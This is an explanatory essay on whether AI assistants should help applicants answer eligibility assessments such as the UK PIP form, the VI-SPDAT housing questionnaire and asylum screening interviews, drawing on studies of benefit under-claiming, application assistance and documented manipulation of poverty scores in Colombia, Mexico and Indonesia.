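# Should AI assistants coach people on answering high-stakes eligibility assessments?

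## What counts as coaching on an eligibility assessment?

An eligibility assessment is a form, questionnaire or interview used to decide whether a person receives a benefit, a home or legal protection. Applicants have long asked friends, charities and lawyers for help with these assessments, and they can now ask AI assistants. Suppose a woman in a homeless shelter has an appointment to complete a housing questionnaire. She finds a copy online, pastes it into an assistant and asks what she should answer to get housed. She may only want to know what the questions mean, or whether it is safe to be frank about her drinking. She may also want the highest-scoring answers, whether or not they are true. The assistant can't tell from her message which she wants.

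People use "coaching" loosely for most of the help an assistant could give with an assessment, from a glossary to a false life history. In a narrower sense, coaching is advice on how to answer that is meant to influence the result. It may leave the answers true or make them false, so calling something coaching does not settle whether it is wrong. That depends on the kind of assessment and on what the adviser does to the answer.

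### Three assessments

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a UK benefit for people whose disability or health condition makes daily activities or getting about difficult. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs it in England and Wales. The claimant describes their difficulties on a long form, the PIP2. According to Wolverhampton Council's *A Guide to Form Filling* (2024), a health professional then assesses the claimant and writes a report, and a DWP official uses the form, the report and any medical evidence to decide the claim. At the time of the guide, awards ranged from £28.70 to £184.30 a week.

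DWP checks PIP answers to a moderate degree. Claimants can send in hospital letters, prescriptions and statements from carers, and the department sometimes contacts their doctors. But few claimants meet an assessor in person. Benefits and Work's *Fewer PIP reviews, more WCA reassessments, more face to face* reports that 6% of PIP assessments were face to face in 2024. The government wants to raise this to 30%.

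The Department for Communities' *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), Northern Ireland's version of the form, requires claimants to declare that their information is correct and complete as far as they know, and to accept that knowingly giving false information may end the benefit and lead to prosecution. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment How your disability affects you Information Booklet* (2021) also lists repayment and a financial penalty as possible consequences. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) classes an overpayment caused by a wrong answer as claimant error if nothing suggests fraudulent intent. It classes the overpayment as fraud if there is evidence or suspicion of such intent and the claimant could reasonably be expected to understand how the answer affected their entitlement. Advice about scoring can affect this classification, because a claimant who has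 learned how an answer is scored will find it harder to plead a misunderstanding.

PIP may soon change. DWP's *Timms Review of Personal Independence Payment* (2026) summarises a government-commissioned review, published on 24 November 2026, that found the system no longer fit for purpose. The review recommended improving the PIP2 form in the short run and reforming the benefit later. The government plans a White Paper in the new year.

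The document in front of the woman in the shelter is the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a short questionnaire that many North American communities have used to rank homeless people for housing. Community Solutions and OrgCode Consulting's *VI-SPDAT Manual* (2014), written for the first version, describes a survey that takes ten minutes or less and that an outreach worker or even a volunteer can carry out. Most are yes-or-no questions, and they cover hospital visits, contact with the police, drug use, abuse and other sensitive matters. Under the 2014 rules, a score of ten or more led to an assessment for permanent supportive housing, five to nine led to an assessment for rapid re-housing (shorter-term help), and four or fewer led to neither.

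The score depends on what the person says, apart from a few items that the surveyor fills in by observation. A surveyor who doubts the answers can move on to a fuller assessment that draws on documents and other professionals, but the questionnaire itself includes no such check, so communities rely on trust. In San Diego, the Regional Task Force on Homelessness' *VI-SPDAT Messaging* (2025) instructs outreach workers to build rapport before they begin, partly so that the data will be accurate. The manual's sample script attaches no penalty to a false answer and appeals to the respondent's own interest in getting the right support. A false answer may still have consequences later. When Racine, Wisconsin, replaced the VI-SPDAT, Racine CoC (2023), which coordinates homeless services there, kept self-report for the ranking and left verification to the point of entry into a housing project. An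 applicant whose account fails verification could presumably lose the place.

OrgCode stopped developing the tool after 2020, and the National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022) reports that evaluations of it are mixed and that some answers may vary by interviewer. Communities have still been slow to replace it. San Diego was using it in January 2025 as one part of a larger assessment, and King County, which includes Seattle, was still collecting examples of alternatives that September, according to KCRHA's *Coordinated Entry Updates* (2025).

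An asylum screening interview comes near the start of a claim for protection from persecution. The main example in the United States is the credible fear interview, in which an asylum officer questions a person whom the government could otherwise deport without a full hearing. The claim goes forward if the officer finds a significant possibility that the person could establish a right to asylum. Otherwise the person faces removal unless an immigration judge reverses the finding, so a wrong refusal can send a refugee back to the people they fled. Few applicants can document what happened to them, so the officer relies heavily on their account and on general information about the country. Later decision-makers may compare the interview record with the applicant's later statements, so a false detail can damage an otherwise sound claim. Knowingly filing a fabricated asylum application can also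 permanently bar a person from almost all US immigration benefits.

### Entitlements and rationed goods

PIP is an entitlement, so the state owes it to everyone who meets the criteria, with no limit on the number of awards. The Timms Review would keep it an entitlement, according to the Campaign for Disability Justice's *The Timms Review* (2026). DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* (2026) reports that 43% of new claims under the normal rules over five years ended in an award. Officials can refuse a claim if they decide that the claimant does not meet the criteria. Under the rules in DWP's booklet, they can also end a claim if the form does not come back in time or if the claimant misses an assessment without good reason.

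Subsidised housing for homeless people is usually a rationed good, meaning that a fixed supply goes to the applicants who rank highest. OrgCode explains that it helped create the VI-SPDAT to share out "deeply limited resources" more fairly than by serving whoever comes first or rewarding good behaviour. The manual compares this to hospital emergency staff deciding whom to treat first after a disaster. When one person's score goes up, somebody else waits longer. Asylum is closer to PIP in this respect, because refugee law doesn't limit how many people can qualify, although applicants do compete for officers' and judges' time.

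The distinction is not entirely clear, because entitlements cost public money and governments respond to that cost. DWP expects to save £1.9 billion from a package that includes more face-to-face assessments. An exaggerated PIP claim takes nothing from the next claimant, but many such claims could lead to stricter checks for everyone.

### Six kinds of help with one question

Preparing food is the first activity on the PIP2 form. Claimants have to say whether their condition affects it, then describe each difficulty: how often it occurs, on good days and bad, what causes it, what aids or help they use, and what help they need but do not get. Suppose a man with arthritis in both hands cannot grip a knife on about four days a week, so his daughter chops the vegetables. On the other three days he cooks alone, slowly. He has written "I manage" and asks an assistant to look at his answer.

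The assistant can start by explaining the question. Preparing food means making a simple one-course meal for one person, which includes peeling, chopping, opening tins and using a hob or microwave. The claimant should consider whether he can do this safely and without supervision. A man who says he "manages" because his daughter does the chopping has probably misunderstood the question. DWP's own booklet gives explanations like this, and VI-SPDAT surveyors promise to clarify any question a respondent does not understand.

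The assistant can also help him recall facts he forgot. *Q3*, a guide to this question from the British charity Citizens Advice, lists prompts such as whether anyone checks on the claimant and whether there is a risk of burning or scalding. When asked about these, he remembers that he dropped a pan of boiling water last winter. The designers of the VI-SPDAT likewise told surveyors to count back through the past six months aloud with the respondent, because this makes recall more accurate.

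The next kind of coaching is helping an applicant word true facts clearly. A coach might help an applicant replace "I manage" with "About four days a week I cannot grip a knife because my fingers are stiff and painful. My daughter chops vegetables for me. On other days I cook alone, but slowly." These sentences follow the pattern of the examples printed on the form. At its best, this is truthful advocacy, which means helping an applicant make the strongest case that the facts support.

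Score-led advice, by contrast, starts from what earns points and works back to what the applicant should say. The charity Turn2us publishes the scale for cooking. A claimant who needs an aid such as a stool gets two points, and one who can cook only under supervision gets four. An assistant working from that scale would ask the man whether anybody watches him in the kitchen. His daughter often sits there while he cooks, and before he saw the scale he would have called that company rather than supervision.

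An applicant exaggerates when he overstates something real, such as by saying he has a difficulty every day when he has it four days a week, or by leaving out the meals he cooks slowly on his own. Inventing means adding made-up facts, such as a burn that needed hospital treatment or a carer he does not have.

Most of these are easy to judge. Explaining the question and drawing out forgotten facts help the claimant tell the institution what it wants to know, and institutions do both themselves. Some care is still needed, because a long list of possible difficulties can suggest answers to the claimant. Exaggerating and inventing are both gaming, which means changing answers or facts to get a better result than a true account would give. A claimant who does either signs a false declaration. Wolverhampton Council also warns that overstating difficulties undermines the credibility of everything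 else on the form, including at a later appeal.

Wording is harder to judge, because true sentences can mislead. If the assistant deletes the man's line about the days when he cooks alone, the rest of his answer is still accurate, but the official will probably assume he never does. The PIP2 form at least provides a standard, since claimants have to describe good days as well as bad and declare that the information is complete. Wolverhampton Council tells claimants not to answer solely from their worst day and to avoid the word "agony" unless it is accurate. A yes-or-no questionnaire gives less guidance. One VI-SPDAT question is whether the respondent has any problems concentrating or remembering things. A person who sometimes misses appointments could answer either way in good faith, so an adviser could nudge her towards yes without lying.

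Score-led advice is also difficult because the same question can help an applicant notice a real need or lead him to overstate one, and the assistant may be unable to tell which has happened. The daughter in the kitchen may sit there because her father drops pans, and the scale has helped him notice a need he had stopped seeing. She may also just like to talk, and the scale has given him a reason to call it supervision. Respectable advisers do disclose the scale. Wolverhampton Council offers residents a guide to the points so that they know beforehand how their limitations should score. It also tells them not to repeat the legal terms to the department, but to describe the help they need and let the decision-maker decide whether it amounts to "supervision". The council therefore seems to accept that applicants may know the scale, provided that their answers are still based on their own lives.

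### Three considerations in conflict

The applicant's interest is the most immediate consideration. The help at stake may be a weekly income, a home or safety from persecution, and people lose it by under-claiming, either by not applying or by describing their situation as better than it is. Wolverhampton Council notes that many claimants find it hard to share personal information, that gaps in the form can lose them an award, and that a point or two can decide the outcome. This is a strong reason to help the man who wrote "I manage" and the woman who is ashamed of her drinking, but on its face it is also a reason to give them both whatever answers would qualify them.

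Honesty toward the institution conflicts with that. The institution has asked for a true account and acts on it, often with little other evidence. Answers to the VI-SPDAT carry more weight than its designers intended. OrgCode describes the questionnaire as a triage tool to be followed by a fuller assessment, and complains that many communities treated its score as the decision. A serious reply on the applicant's behalf is that a literally true answer to a poor question can give a false picture. The Timms Review found that the PIP assessment does not properly reflect conditions that come and go. But an applicant who wants to exaggerate can make the same argument, and the assistant has only the applicant's word for which facts the form has missed.

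Fairness to other applicants is the easiest of the three to overlook, because those applicants are not in the conversation. Some are competing for the same flat. Others answered the same questions with no help, or were too proud or too confused to describe their lives fully. If the woman in the shelter moves up the list and gets the home she asked about, someone else waits longer. If she moved up because an assistant helped her report a real illness she would have left out, the ranking has become more accurate, though a person with the same illness and no assistant is now behind her. If the illness was invented, she may have displaced someone in greater need.

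## What do honest applicants lose when they get no help?

The man with arthritis who wrote "I manage" risked losing an award because he made his life sound easier than it is. A pensioner who has never heard of a benefit loses all of it. Both are under-claiming, and neither is being dishonest. The case for letting AI assistants help with eligibility assessments rests largely on people like them, so its strength depends on how common under-claiming is and how much getting help reduces it.

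### How much goes unclaimed

Ghelani, Godoy and Hession (2025) estimate in *Missing Out 2025* that more than seven million households in Great Britain are missing out on £24.1 billion of support in 2025/26. They wrote the report for Policy in Practice, which makes benefits calculators and so has some interest in a large total. The total includes social tariffs (cheaper bills for poorer customers) as well as benefits.

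Official estimates are much narrower. In *Income-related benefits* (2025), DWP covered only two benefits for people of pension age and said it could not currently estimate take-up of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. One of the two is Pension Credit, which tops up the incomes of poorer pensioners. Up to 910,000 families missed out on as much as £2.5 billion of it in the year ending 2024, according to IFA Magazine's *Call for stronger pension awareness as almost a million retirees miss out*, and the average loss was about £2,600 a year. DWP has since released estimates for the following year, according to a minister's written answer in UK Parliament's *Pensioners* (2026).

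People who do claim can also receive too little. DWP calls this "unfulfilled eligibility", which arises when claimants give wrong information or do not report a change in their circumstances (*Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system*, 2026). According to Workplace Journal's *One in 10 pension credit claimants miss out on entitlement* (2025), one in ten Pension Credit claimants lost money this way in the year ending 2025. These households, about 140,000 of them, lost an average of £700 each, or £100 million in all.

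Claimants' mistakes therefore cost pensioners a small fraction of the Pension Credit they lose by never claiming. PIP may well be different. Pension Credit depends mainly on income and savings, which a claimant can look up, but a PIP award depends on how the claimant describes an ordinary day.

### Why people under-claim

Many people do not know that they qualify. DWP's *Pension Credit journeys* (2026) interviewed pensioners who received the benefit and others who seemed entitled to it but did not receive it. Most knew roughly what Pension Credit was, but Actuarial Post's *Pension credit applications down by 36 percent* reports that many did not know they were eligible, or assumed that their savings, home or partner's income ruled them out. The interviews cannot show how common each mistake is among pensioners generally, but they suggest that advertising the benefit by name would not be enough,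 because these pensioners needed somebody to apply the rules to their own case.

The effort of claiming puts other people off. A claimant may have to find documents, fill in a long form, attend an interview, and start again if refused. Turn2us' *Stigma in the system* quotes a survey respondent who was turned down twice and had to go to a tribunal, which made their mental health worse. The charity found that complexity and stigma together led people to delay claiming until they were in crisis.

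Shame can also put people off claiming in less obvious ways. A person may feel that benefits are for somebody else, or may dislike telling a stranger that she cannot wash without help. Relatives sometimes persuade such people to claim. BBC's *Seven million households missing out on benefits and support* describes how Andrea Paterson persuaded her mother to claim attendance allowance, a benefit for older people who need care, on behalf of her father. The money helped her parents with rising energy costs.

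The last cause is that people describe a good day, out of pride or because they no longer notice the help they get. This form of under-claiming is the hardest to count, because economists can use survey data to estimate who has a low enough income for Pension Credit, but not how many people understated their pain.

### What happened when people got help

The most detailed evidence comes from a trial in Pennsylvania. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) studied SNAP, the US programme that helps people on low incomes buy food, in *Take-up and Targeting*. Only 42% of eligible older people received SNAP in 2012, compared with 83% of all eligible people. The researchers worked with Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit that helps people claim benefits, to identify about 30,000 people aged 60 or over who had Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, but not SNAP. Most of them probably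 qualified for it.

The researchers randomly divided them into three equal groups. One group received a letter saying they were likely to be eligible and giving a phone number for the state office, and most of them later received a reminder postcard. A second group received almost the same mail, but with a number for Benefits Data Trust. Its staff asked callers questions, told them what they would probably receive, filled in and submitted the application, helped them collect documents and dealt with any later queries from the state. The third group received nothing.

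| Group | Enrolled within nine months | Average monthly benefit of those enrolled | Outreach cost per extra enrollee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 6% | $146 | none |
| Information only | 11% | $115 | about $20 |
| Information plus application help | 18% | $101 | about $60 |

Roughly 30% of each contacted group phoned. About 60% of the callers offered help went on to apply, compared with about 30% of those given only information. Since the letters were nearly identical, the help probably accounts for the difference. The state approved about three-quarters of applications in every group. Help therefore seems to have worked mainly by getting people to apply, and it did not prompt large numbers of hopeless claims.

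In a trial of American student aid, families benefited more from help with the application form than from information alone. The form, called the FAFSA, is the federal application for help with college costs. Bettinger, Long and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions*, ran the trial through the tax preparation firm H&R Block. Some families got help with the form and information about aid, while others got only the information. Among high school seniors whose parents got both, the share who completed two years of college within three years rose from 28% to 36%. The families who got only information did no better than those who got neither. The trial covered 26,162 people at 156 tax offices in Ohio and North Carolina, and the help cost about $88 per participant, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in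 College Decisions*.

British evidence on Pension Credit is less rigorous but points the same way. A UK parliamentary committee noted that take-up had stayed at about two-thirds for around ten years. A year of efforts by DWP and 200 local authorities had produced 60,000 extra awards, when an officially estimated 700,000 eligible households were not claiming. The committee concluded that pensioners needed encouragement and help in person, from friends and family or community organisations they trusted.

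Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the effect of closing some of the US Social Security Administration's local offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. They used administrative records of closing dates, waiting times and applicants' zip codes. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10% and the number of people receiving disability benefits fell by 16%, and the decline persisted. The losses were greatest among people with moderately severe conditions and little education. Crowding at neighbouring offices seems to have mattered more than the longer journey.

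Applications fell by 10% but successful ones fell by 16%, which suggests that the people who gave up were more likely to qualify than the average applicant. Suppose that 100 people near an office used to apply and 50 succeeded. After the closure, 90 apply and 42 succeed. If those 90 do as well as they would have done before, eight of the ten people who gave up would have qualified, compared with half of the original hundred. Equitable Growth's *Who loses disability insurance when it’s harder to apply?* makes the same inference from an earlier version of the figures. Another possible explanation is that some of the 90 sent in weaker applications because nobody had helped them. In that case too, people who met the criteria lost out because they had no help.

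These helpers mostly got people to apply and completed the form with them, which is not quite coaching in the narrow sense. Lawyers come closer, because their job is to win the claim. In US disability claims, their fee is usually 25% of the claimant's back pay, up to $6,000, according to NBER's *Legal Representation in Social Security Disability Insurance Claims*. Back pay grows while a case drags on, so critics have suspected lawyers of putting their own interests first. However, Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2022), in *Legal Representation in Disability Claims*, found that claimants who had a representative from the start were more likely to win at the first decision and less likely to appeal, and their cases finished nearly a year sooner. Their chance of winning in the end did not detectably change.

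If early representation had worked by winning awards for people who did not qualify, the final number of awards would probably have risen. The result looks more like good advocacy, with the same people getting the same benefit without a year of waiting. But it is limited evidence that coaching is honest, because representatives have long been very common in appeal hearings, and many of the claimants who had no lawyer at the start would have had one later. The study is therefore much better evidence about when claimants should get a lawyer than about what would happen if they never had one.

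### Do burdens keep out the right people?

A respectable economic argument against making applications easier goes back to Nichols and Zeckhauser's *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982). A government wants to help people who cannot earn much, but it cannot observe what someone could earn, so some people who could earn more may work fewer hours to qualify. MIT's teaching note *14.41 Public Economics, 2002 Section Handout #11* (2002) calls them "impostors". A tedious application can discourage them. Suppose a benefit is worth $100 and the form takes five hours. Someone who could earn $30 an hour would give up $150 to complete it, so they don't apply. Someone who could earn only $10 an hour would give up $50, so they do. The form screens out the first person without an official having to find out what either could earn, and the government can spend the money it saves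 on the second, who needs it.

This works only if the burden weighs more heavily on people who need the benefit less. Deshpande and Li show in their appendix that the same model gives the opposite result when applying is harder for less able people, as it may be if the difficulty lies in understanding the form. Behavioural economists add that poverty uses up attention, leaving people less able to deal with paperwork. The objection seems especially strong for disability benefits, because a brain injury or severe depression may both entitle a person to help and stop them from finishing the form.

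The office closures are evidence against Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument, because when applying became harder, the people who dropped out were, if anything, more likely to qualify than those who stayed. The Pennsylvania trial gives their argument some support, because making it easier to apply brought in people who were, on average, less needy. SNAP pays more to people with lower incomes, and as the table shows, average benefits were lower in both contacted groups. The averages imply that the extra enrollees received roughly $80 a month, compared with $146 for people who enrolled without any contact. The extra enrollees also had fewer chronic illnesses and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their first language.

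But the theory does not explain the 70% who never phoned. They looked worse off than the callers on every measure of need, with more illness and higher predicted benefits, so the usual burdens had not screened them out for lack of need. They may not have opened the letter, or may have read it and done nothing. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo suggest there may be many people in serious need whom neither the ordinary system nor a letter with a phone number can reach.

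"Less needy" is also relative. Everyone in the trial already had Medicaid, and the extra enrollees had met SNAP's criteria. SNAP is an entitlement, so they did not take food from anybody poorer, although they did cost public money. Whether that money was well spent depends on why they had not applied before. In simplified form, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's model has a person apply when

(1 + ε) × B > c

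where B is the benefit she can expect, c is what applying costs her in time, effort and embarrassment, and ε is her error in judging the benefit. If ε is zero, she judges correctly. A person who judges correctly and is only just persuaded to apply gains almost nothing, because the trouble of applying cancels out nearly all of the benefit. If ε is well below zero, she has been turning down something valuable by mistake, and a letter could make her much better off.

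The second possibility is more likely, at least for the poorest. Enrollees who qualified for more than the minimum received an average of $178 a month, or about $6,400 over the three years before they had to prove their eligibility again. With a three-in-four chance of approval, applying was worth about $4,800. It took around five hours, which Finkelstein and Notowidigdo generously valued at $75. A person deterred only by the time would have to underestimate the benefit by more than 98% to decide against applying. A person who valued the benefit correctly would have to find applying so unpleasant that she would give up about $4,700 to avoid it. Some people may feel that much shame, but a letter and a postcard probably would not have changed their minds. Some of the people who enrolled after getting only information had been missing out on thousands of dollars.

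Finkelstein and Notowidigdo still conclude that the help would have done considerably more good if it had reached needier people. That is a reason to look harder for the people who never phone, but not much of a reason to turn away a caller who qualifies.

### How far this applies to AI assistants

In all four studies, people gave the help. Software already does some of the earlier work, such as estimating what a household could claim. Policy in Practice's *Missing out 2025* (2025), a webinar on its figures, credits a benefits calculator phone line at the building society Nationwide with unlocking £1.2 million in four weeks. Nationwide (2026) also offers callers expert support, so this is not a test of software alone. After getting an estimate, a household still has to apply, and many of the Pennsylvania callers without help stopped at that step.

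Unlike a calculator, an AI assistant can explain a question, ask about facts the applicant has left out and draft an answer. This makes it more like the staff at Benefits Data Trust than like a letter. But those staff also submitted the form and stayed with the case until the state decided. An assistant that drafts a good answer but leaves the applicant to find the bank statements may have a smaller effect. It could also do harm that a letter would not, since a wrong answer about eligibility might discourage someone who qualifies from applying.

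The larger problem may be reaching the people who need help. An assistant that waits for questions helps people who think to ask, and in Pennsylvania the people who didn't call were the ones in greatest need. Someone too ashamed to tell a neighbour about her drinking might tell a machine, but the four studies don't show whether she would.

They also provide little evidence on whether help keeps answers true. SNAP and student aid depend heavily on income, which officials can check against documents, so helpers had limited opportunity to encourage false answers. The VI-SPDAT has no such check, so counting how many people got housed would not show whether helpers had drawn out forgotten facts or encouraged false answers. A useful trial of AI help would have to count awards and also compare a sample of the answers with medical records or a fuller interview.

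## How have benefits and housing questionnaires been gamed?

Governments in poorer countries often can't check incomes against documents as SNAP officials do, because most people there farm or work for cash and have no reliable record of their earnings. Instead, these governments ask about things that tend to go with poverty, such as having an earth floor or no fridge. Economists call this a proxy-means test. Like the VI-SPDAT, it turns a few dozen short answers into a score that helps determine who gets aid.

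Researchers have studied manipulation of these tests in Colombia, Mexico and Indonesia. Both the extent of the manipulation and who did it matter. An AI assistant talks to applicants, so evidence that applicants slant their answers is directly relevant to how it should behave, but evidence that mayors rewrite the forms is not.

### Colombia's poverty score

In 1994 Colombian municipalities began interviewing households for a register called SISBEN. Each family received a score from 0 for the poorest to 100 for the least poor, based on its housing, utilities, education and household make-up. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring software, but local officials ran the interviews and processed the answers. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the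 records of about 18 million people in towns and cities.

They looked for a jump in the distribution of scores. Living conditions vary gradually from family to family, so there should be roughly as many families on 48 as on 47. Suppose a town has 1,000 families at each score from 45 to 50, and a family needs 47 or lower to qualify. Somebody then lowers the scores of 300 families at each of 48, 49 and 50, spreading them evenly over 45, 46 and 47. There are now 1,300 families at each score from 45 to 47 and only 700 at each score from 48 to 50. Each altered record may look ordinary, but a graph of all the scores drops sharply just above the cut-off. The graph cannot show which families' scores were changed or who changed them.

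Some time after July 1997, Colombia's central government explained the scoring formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. The distribution of scores had no clear, sharp drop until 1998, when one appeared at exactly 47. The drop grew until 2003.

Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations. To check whether the formula itself produced more scores just below 47 than just above it, they worked through about 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump. Scores were also smooth when they applied the formula to ordinary household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a benefit to gain. Colombia's 1999 recession might have pushed more families below the line, but it is therefore unlikely to explain the jump. Interviewers had not shifted towards poorer neighbourhoods over the years either.

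The records also contain clues about who was responsible. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched, so the culprits had generally changed the answers rather than the total. The researchers then searched for places and months in which an unusually large share of families had almost identical answers, and found about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with half of the people in a representative survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. The interviews also had the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry worker. The people lived in different neighbourhoods, so applicants copying from their neighbours could hardly have produced these matches.

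Local politicians had a motive, because families who gained health insurance might vote for the party that had arranged it. Camacho and Conover's model gives the share of people above the cut-off whose scores a mayor would lower:

p = ψφRb(1 − F) / c

R is what winning the election is worth to the mayor, b is what a lower score is worth to a voter, and F is the share of people who already qualify. The two Greek letters represent how easily a favour can swing votes and how close the contest is. As c rises, cheating becomes harder and the risk of getting caught grows. Publishing the formula reduced c, because officials no longer had to guess which answers would bring a family's score under the cutoff.

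The data fit the model fairly well. The cliff was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, but only in the six months before the vote. It was also slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers, both of which might make cheating riskier, though Camacho and Conover call this evidence only suggestive.

By one rough estimate, about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, in a country of roughly 40 million, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. The three million is about seven times the number of people whose answers looked suspicious in themselves. The estimate also doesn't show how much harm was done. Changing the scores may have done some good if the families who moved below the line were really poor and the formula had misjudged them. But if officials chose them for their political connections,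 the money could have gone to people in greater need.

Camacho and Conover mention stories of families who hid their possessions or borrowed children for the interview. But most of the evidence from this first version of the register implicates officials.

The evidence that households gamed Colombia's questionnaire is stronger for later versions. The government introduced a new questionnaire and kept the new scoring formula secret. *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), a paper from Colombia's national economic policy council (CONPES), reports that people soon began asking interviewers to record a lower "stratum", the official grade of the area they lived in. A lower stratum reduced their score, and nobody checked whether the recorded stratum was correct. The third version, introduced in 2011, left stratum out.

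Answers about the type of dwelling then began to differ from those in ordinary surveys. One category covered no more than 7% of households in those surveys, but in the register it covered 24% in the fourteen main cities, 32% in other urban areas and 43% in the countryside. CONPES suspected households of manipulating the answer on a large scale. It also noted that municipalities could calculate a provisional score before the official one came out, which had let local staff and citizens find out which changes lowered it. In one of its examples, a family that had lived in a house reported living in a single room, and their score fell from 12 to 5.1 although nothing else about them had changed.

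That family may have been lying, but families do sometimes lose their houses. Much of the register was also out of date. In 2016, 74% of the people on it still had information collected between 2009 and 2011. Focus groups told the government that some of them had avoided an update for fear of losing benefits. The wait for a new score, which averaged three months, may have put others off. The unusual frequencies are good evidence that many households misreported their housing, but the register's errors came from neglect as well as gaming.

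### Possessions in Mexico and Indonesia

Mexico's Oportunidades programme paid poor families cash if their children went to school and the family attended a health clinic. When it expanded to towns and cities in 2002, applicants went to a temporary office and answered questions about their household. *Program Participation under Means-Testing and Self-Selection Targeting Methods* (Coady and Parker, 2005) explains that staff entered the answers into a computer and told applicants at once whether they seemed eligible. Officials were then supposed to visit the applicants who seemed eligible and fill in a second questionnaire at their homes.

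Martinelli and Parker (2009), in *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program*, compared what applicants had said with what the visitors found. Many applicants had hidden possessions, as one would expect. But many had also claimed to own things they lacked. Blattman, in *On the Top Ten list of things I wish I’d thought of*, a blog post, quotes figures from the study for both kinds of false answer, including these:

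| Item hidden | Share of owners who denied having it | Item claimed | Share of those without it who said they had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83% | Toilet | 39% |
| Video recorder | 80% | Tap water | 32% |
| Satellite TV | 74% | Gas stove | 29% |
| Phone | 73% | Concrete floor | 25% |
| Washing machine | 53% | Refrigerator | 12% |

The table's percentages for hidden items are shares of the people who owned them, so it doesn't show that four in five applicants lied about a car. The owners may have been few. If six applicants in a hundred own a car and five of them deny it, 83% of the owners have lied, but only 5% of all applicants have.

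The figures also come from a skewed sample, because officials visited only applicants who had passed at the office. That group includes people who passed after hiding a car but leaves out those who admitted to one and failed, so the rates of hiding are probably higher than among all applicants. The rates of falsely claiming items are probably lower than among all applicants, because a woman who failed after falsely saying she had a toilet never got a home visit. Martinelli (2009), in *Subsidios condicionales a los pobres*, finds this especially worrying, since a visit could reveal a hidden car but couldn't correct the false answer of someone already turned away.

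Martinelli and Parker think that applicants hid items they owned to get the money and claimed items they lacked out of embarrassment. When the benefit was larger, people hid more and falsely claimed less, which fits both motives. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Mexico's Oportunidades*, they pointed out that people most often falsely claimed items that most of their neighbours had. A family in a poor district may be ashamed of having no toilet but not of having no car, since that isn't unusual there.

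Applicants were therefore both gaming and under-claiming on the same form, perhaps even within the same household. If a helper had persuaded everyone to answer truthfully, some car owners would have lost their payments and some families without a toilet would have gained them. A helper who only told applicants to appear as poor as possible would also have corrected those families' answers, but would have made the car owners' answers less accurate.

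*The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people change their answers when they know what the government asks but not how it scores the replies. Indonesia's government keeps its scoring formula secret. In 2015 it sent interviewers to 25 million households to decide who should receive various kinds of help. The researchers worked with the government to vary the questionnaire at random between the 34 provinces. Interviewers in some provinces asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television, and those in the rest asked how many rooms the home had. They also asked about either mobile phone SIM cards or a modern toilet. The government did not use the added questions in its formula, but households had no way of knowing that.

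About six months later, interviewers for a separate national survey asked about all four items everywhere. Households were 15% less likely to report a flat-screen television in provinces where the earlier interviewers had asked about one. People there might have been concealing televisions, or they might have stopped buying them. To find out which, Banerjee and colleagues obtained sales figures from a survey of retailers, which showed no fall in those provinces. They estimate that at least 96% of the drop came from households not reporting televisions they owned.

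This is strong evidence that ordinary households will shade their answers without anyone advising them, and that keeping the scoring formula secret doesn't stop people from guessing what counts. But the effect had disappeared a year later, and the researchers found no similar effect for rooms, toilets or SIM cards. The later survey also didn't affect anybody's benefits, so these households gained nothing by leaving things out. The 15% shows that some caution carried over from the original interviews, but the number of people who hid a television when it might have mattered could have been higher or lower.

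### The VI-SPDAT

None of these studies measured what happens when a helper advises applicants on their answers, as an AI assistant would. Housing assessments are more relevant because caseworkers often know both the client and the questionnaire, but there is much less evidence about these assessments.

*The Systems*, Herner's article in a Nashville street newspaper, describes a version of the VI-SPDAT with 27 yes-or-no questions and a maximum of 17 points. The questions come in small sets, each worth one point, and any answer that suggests higher risk earns that point. In the set on risk of harm, a man who has been attacked since becoming homeless gets one point, and so does a man who has tried to harm himself. A man with both experiences also gets only one point.

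The score ignores severity in other ways. The version Herner describes includes a question about chronic problems with the liver, kidneys, stomach, lungs or heart. Somebody with life-threatening cancer and somebody with a mild condition controlled by medicine would both answer yes. Two people who answer honestly can therefore get the same score even though one is in far greater danger.

Communities set their own rules for using the score. Santa Clara County (2022), in California, told assessors to place single adults who scored four or more in the queue for housing. Those who scored three or fewer received no housing intervention, and assessors referred them to other services, such as benefits and employment programmes. A single point could decide whether a person entered the queue, so clients and their caseworkers have a strong reason to care about a doubtful answer.

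The county's rules for settling doubts favour the client. An assessor may remind clients of what they said before and use other information they have agreed to share, but she must tell them what she is using and give them a chance to correct it. If a client's answer still conflicts with the other information, she must enter the client's answer.

There is an exception, but only for clients who appear to understate their problems. If a client says no to the questions about mental illness or drug use, but the assessor sees him hallucinating or notices needle marks on his arms, she can record what she observed, with a note explaining why she thinks his answer was wrong. Her observation then feeds into the score. The rules contain nothing similar for a client who says yes but shows no sign of the problem, so the county leaves overstatement to be dealt with later.

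That may be sensible, because many mental illnesses are invisible in a short interview, and an assessor who could overrule a yes would often overrule a true one. Old records can also be wrong, particularly if the client hid something from the worker who filled them in. And the county's script warns people that any housing programme will have to verify their eligibility and that dishonest answers could keep them out. However, eligibility is narrower than the score. A programme may ask for proof that an applicant is a veteran or has a disability, but it seems less likely to check how many times he rode in an ambulance in the past six months.

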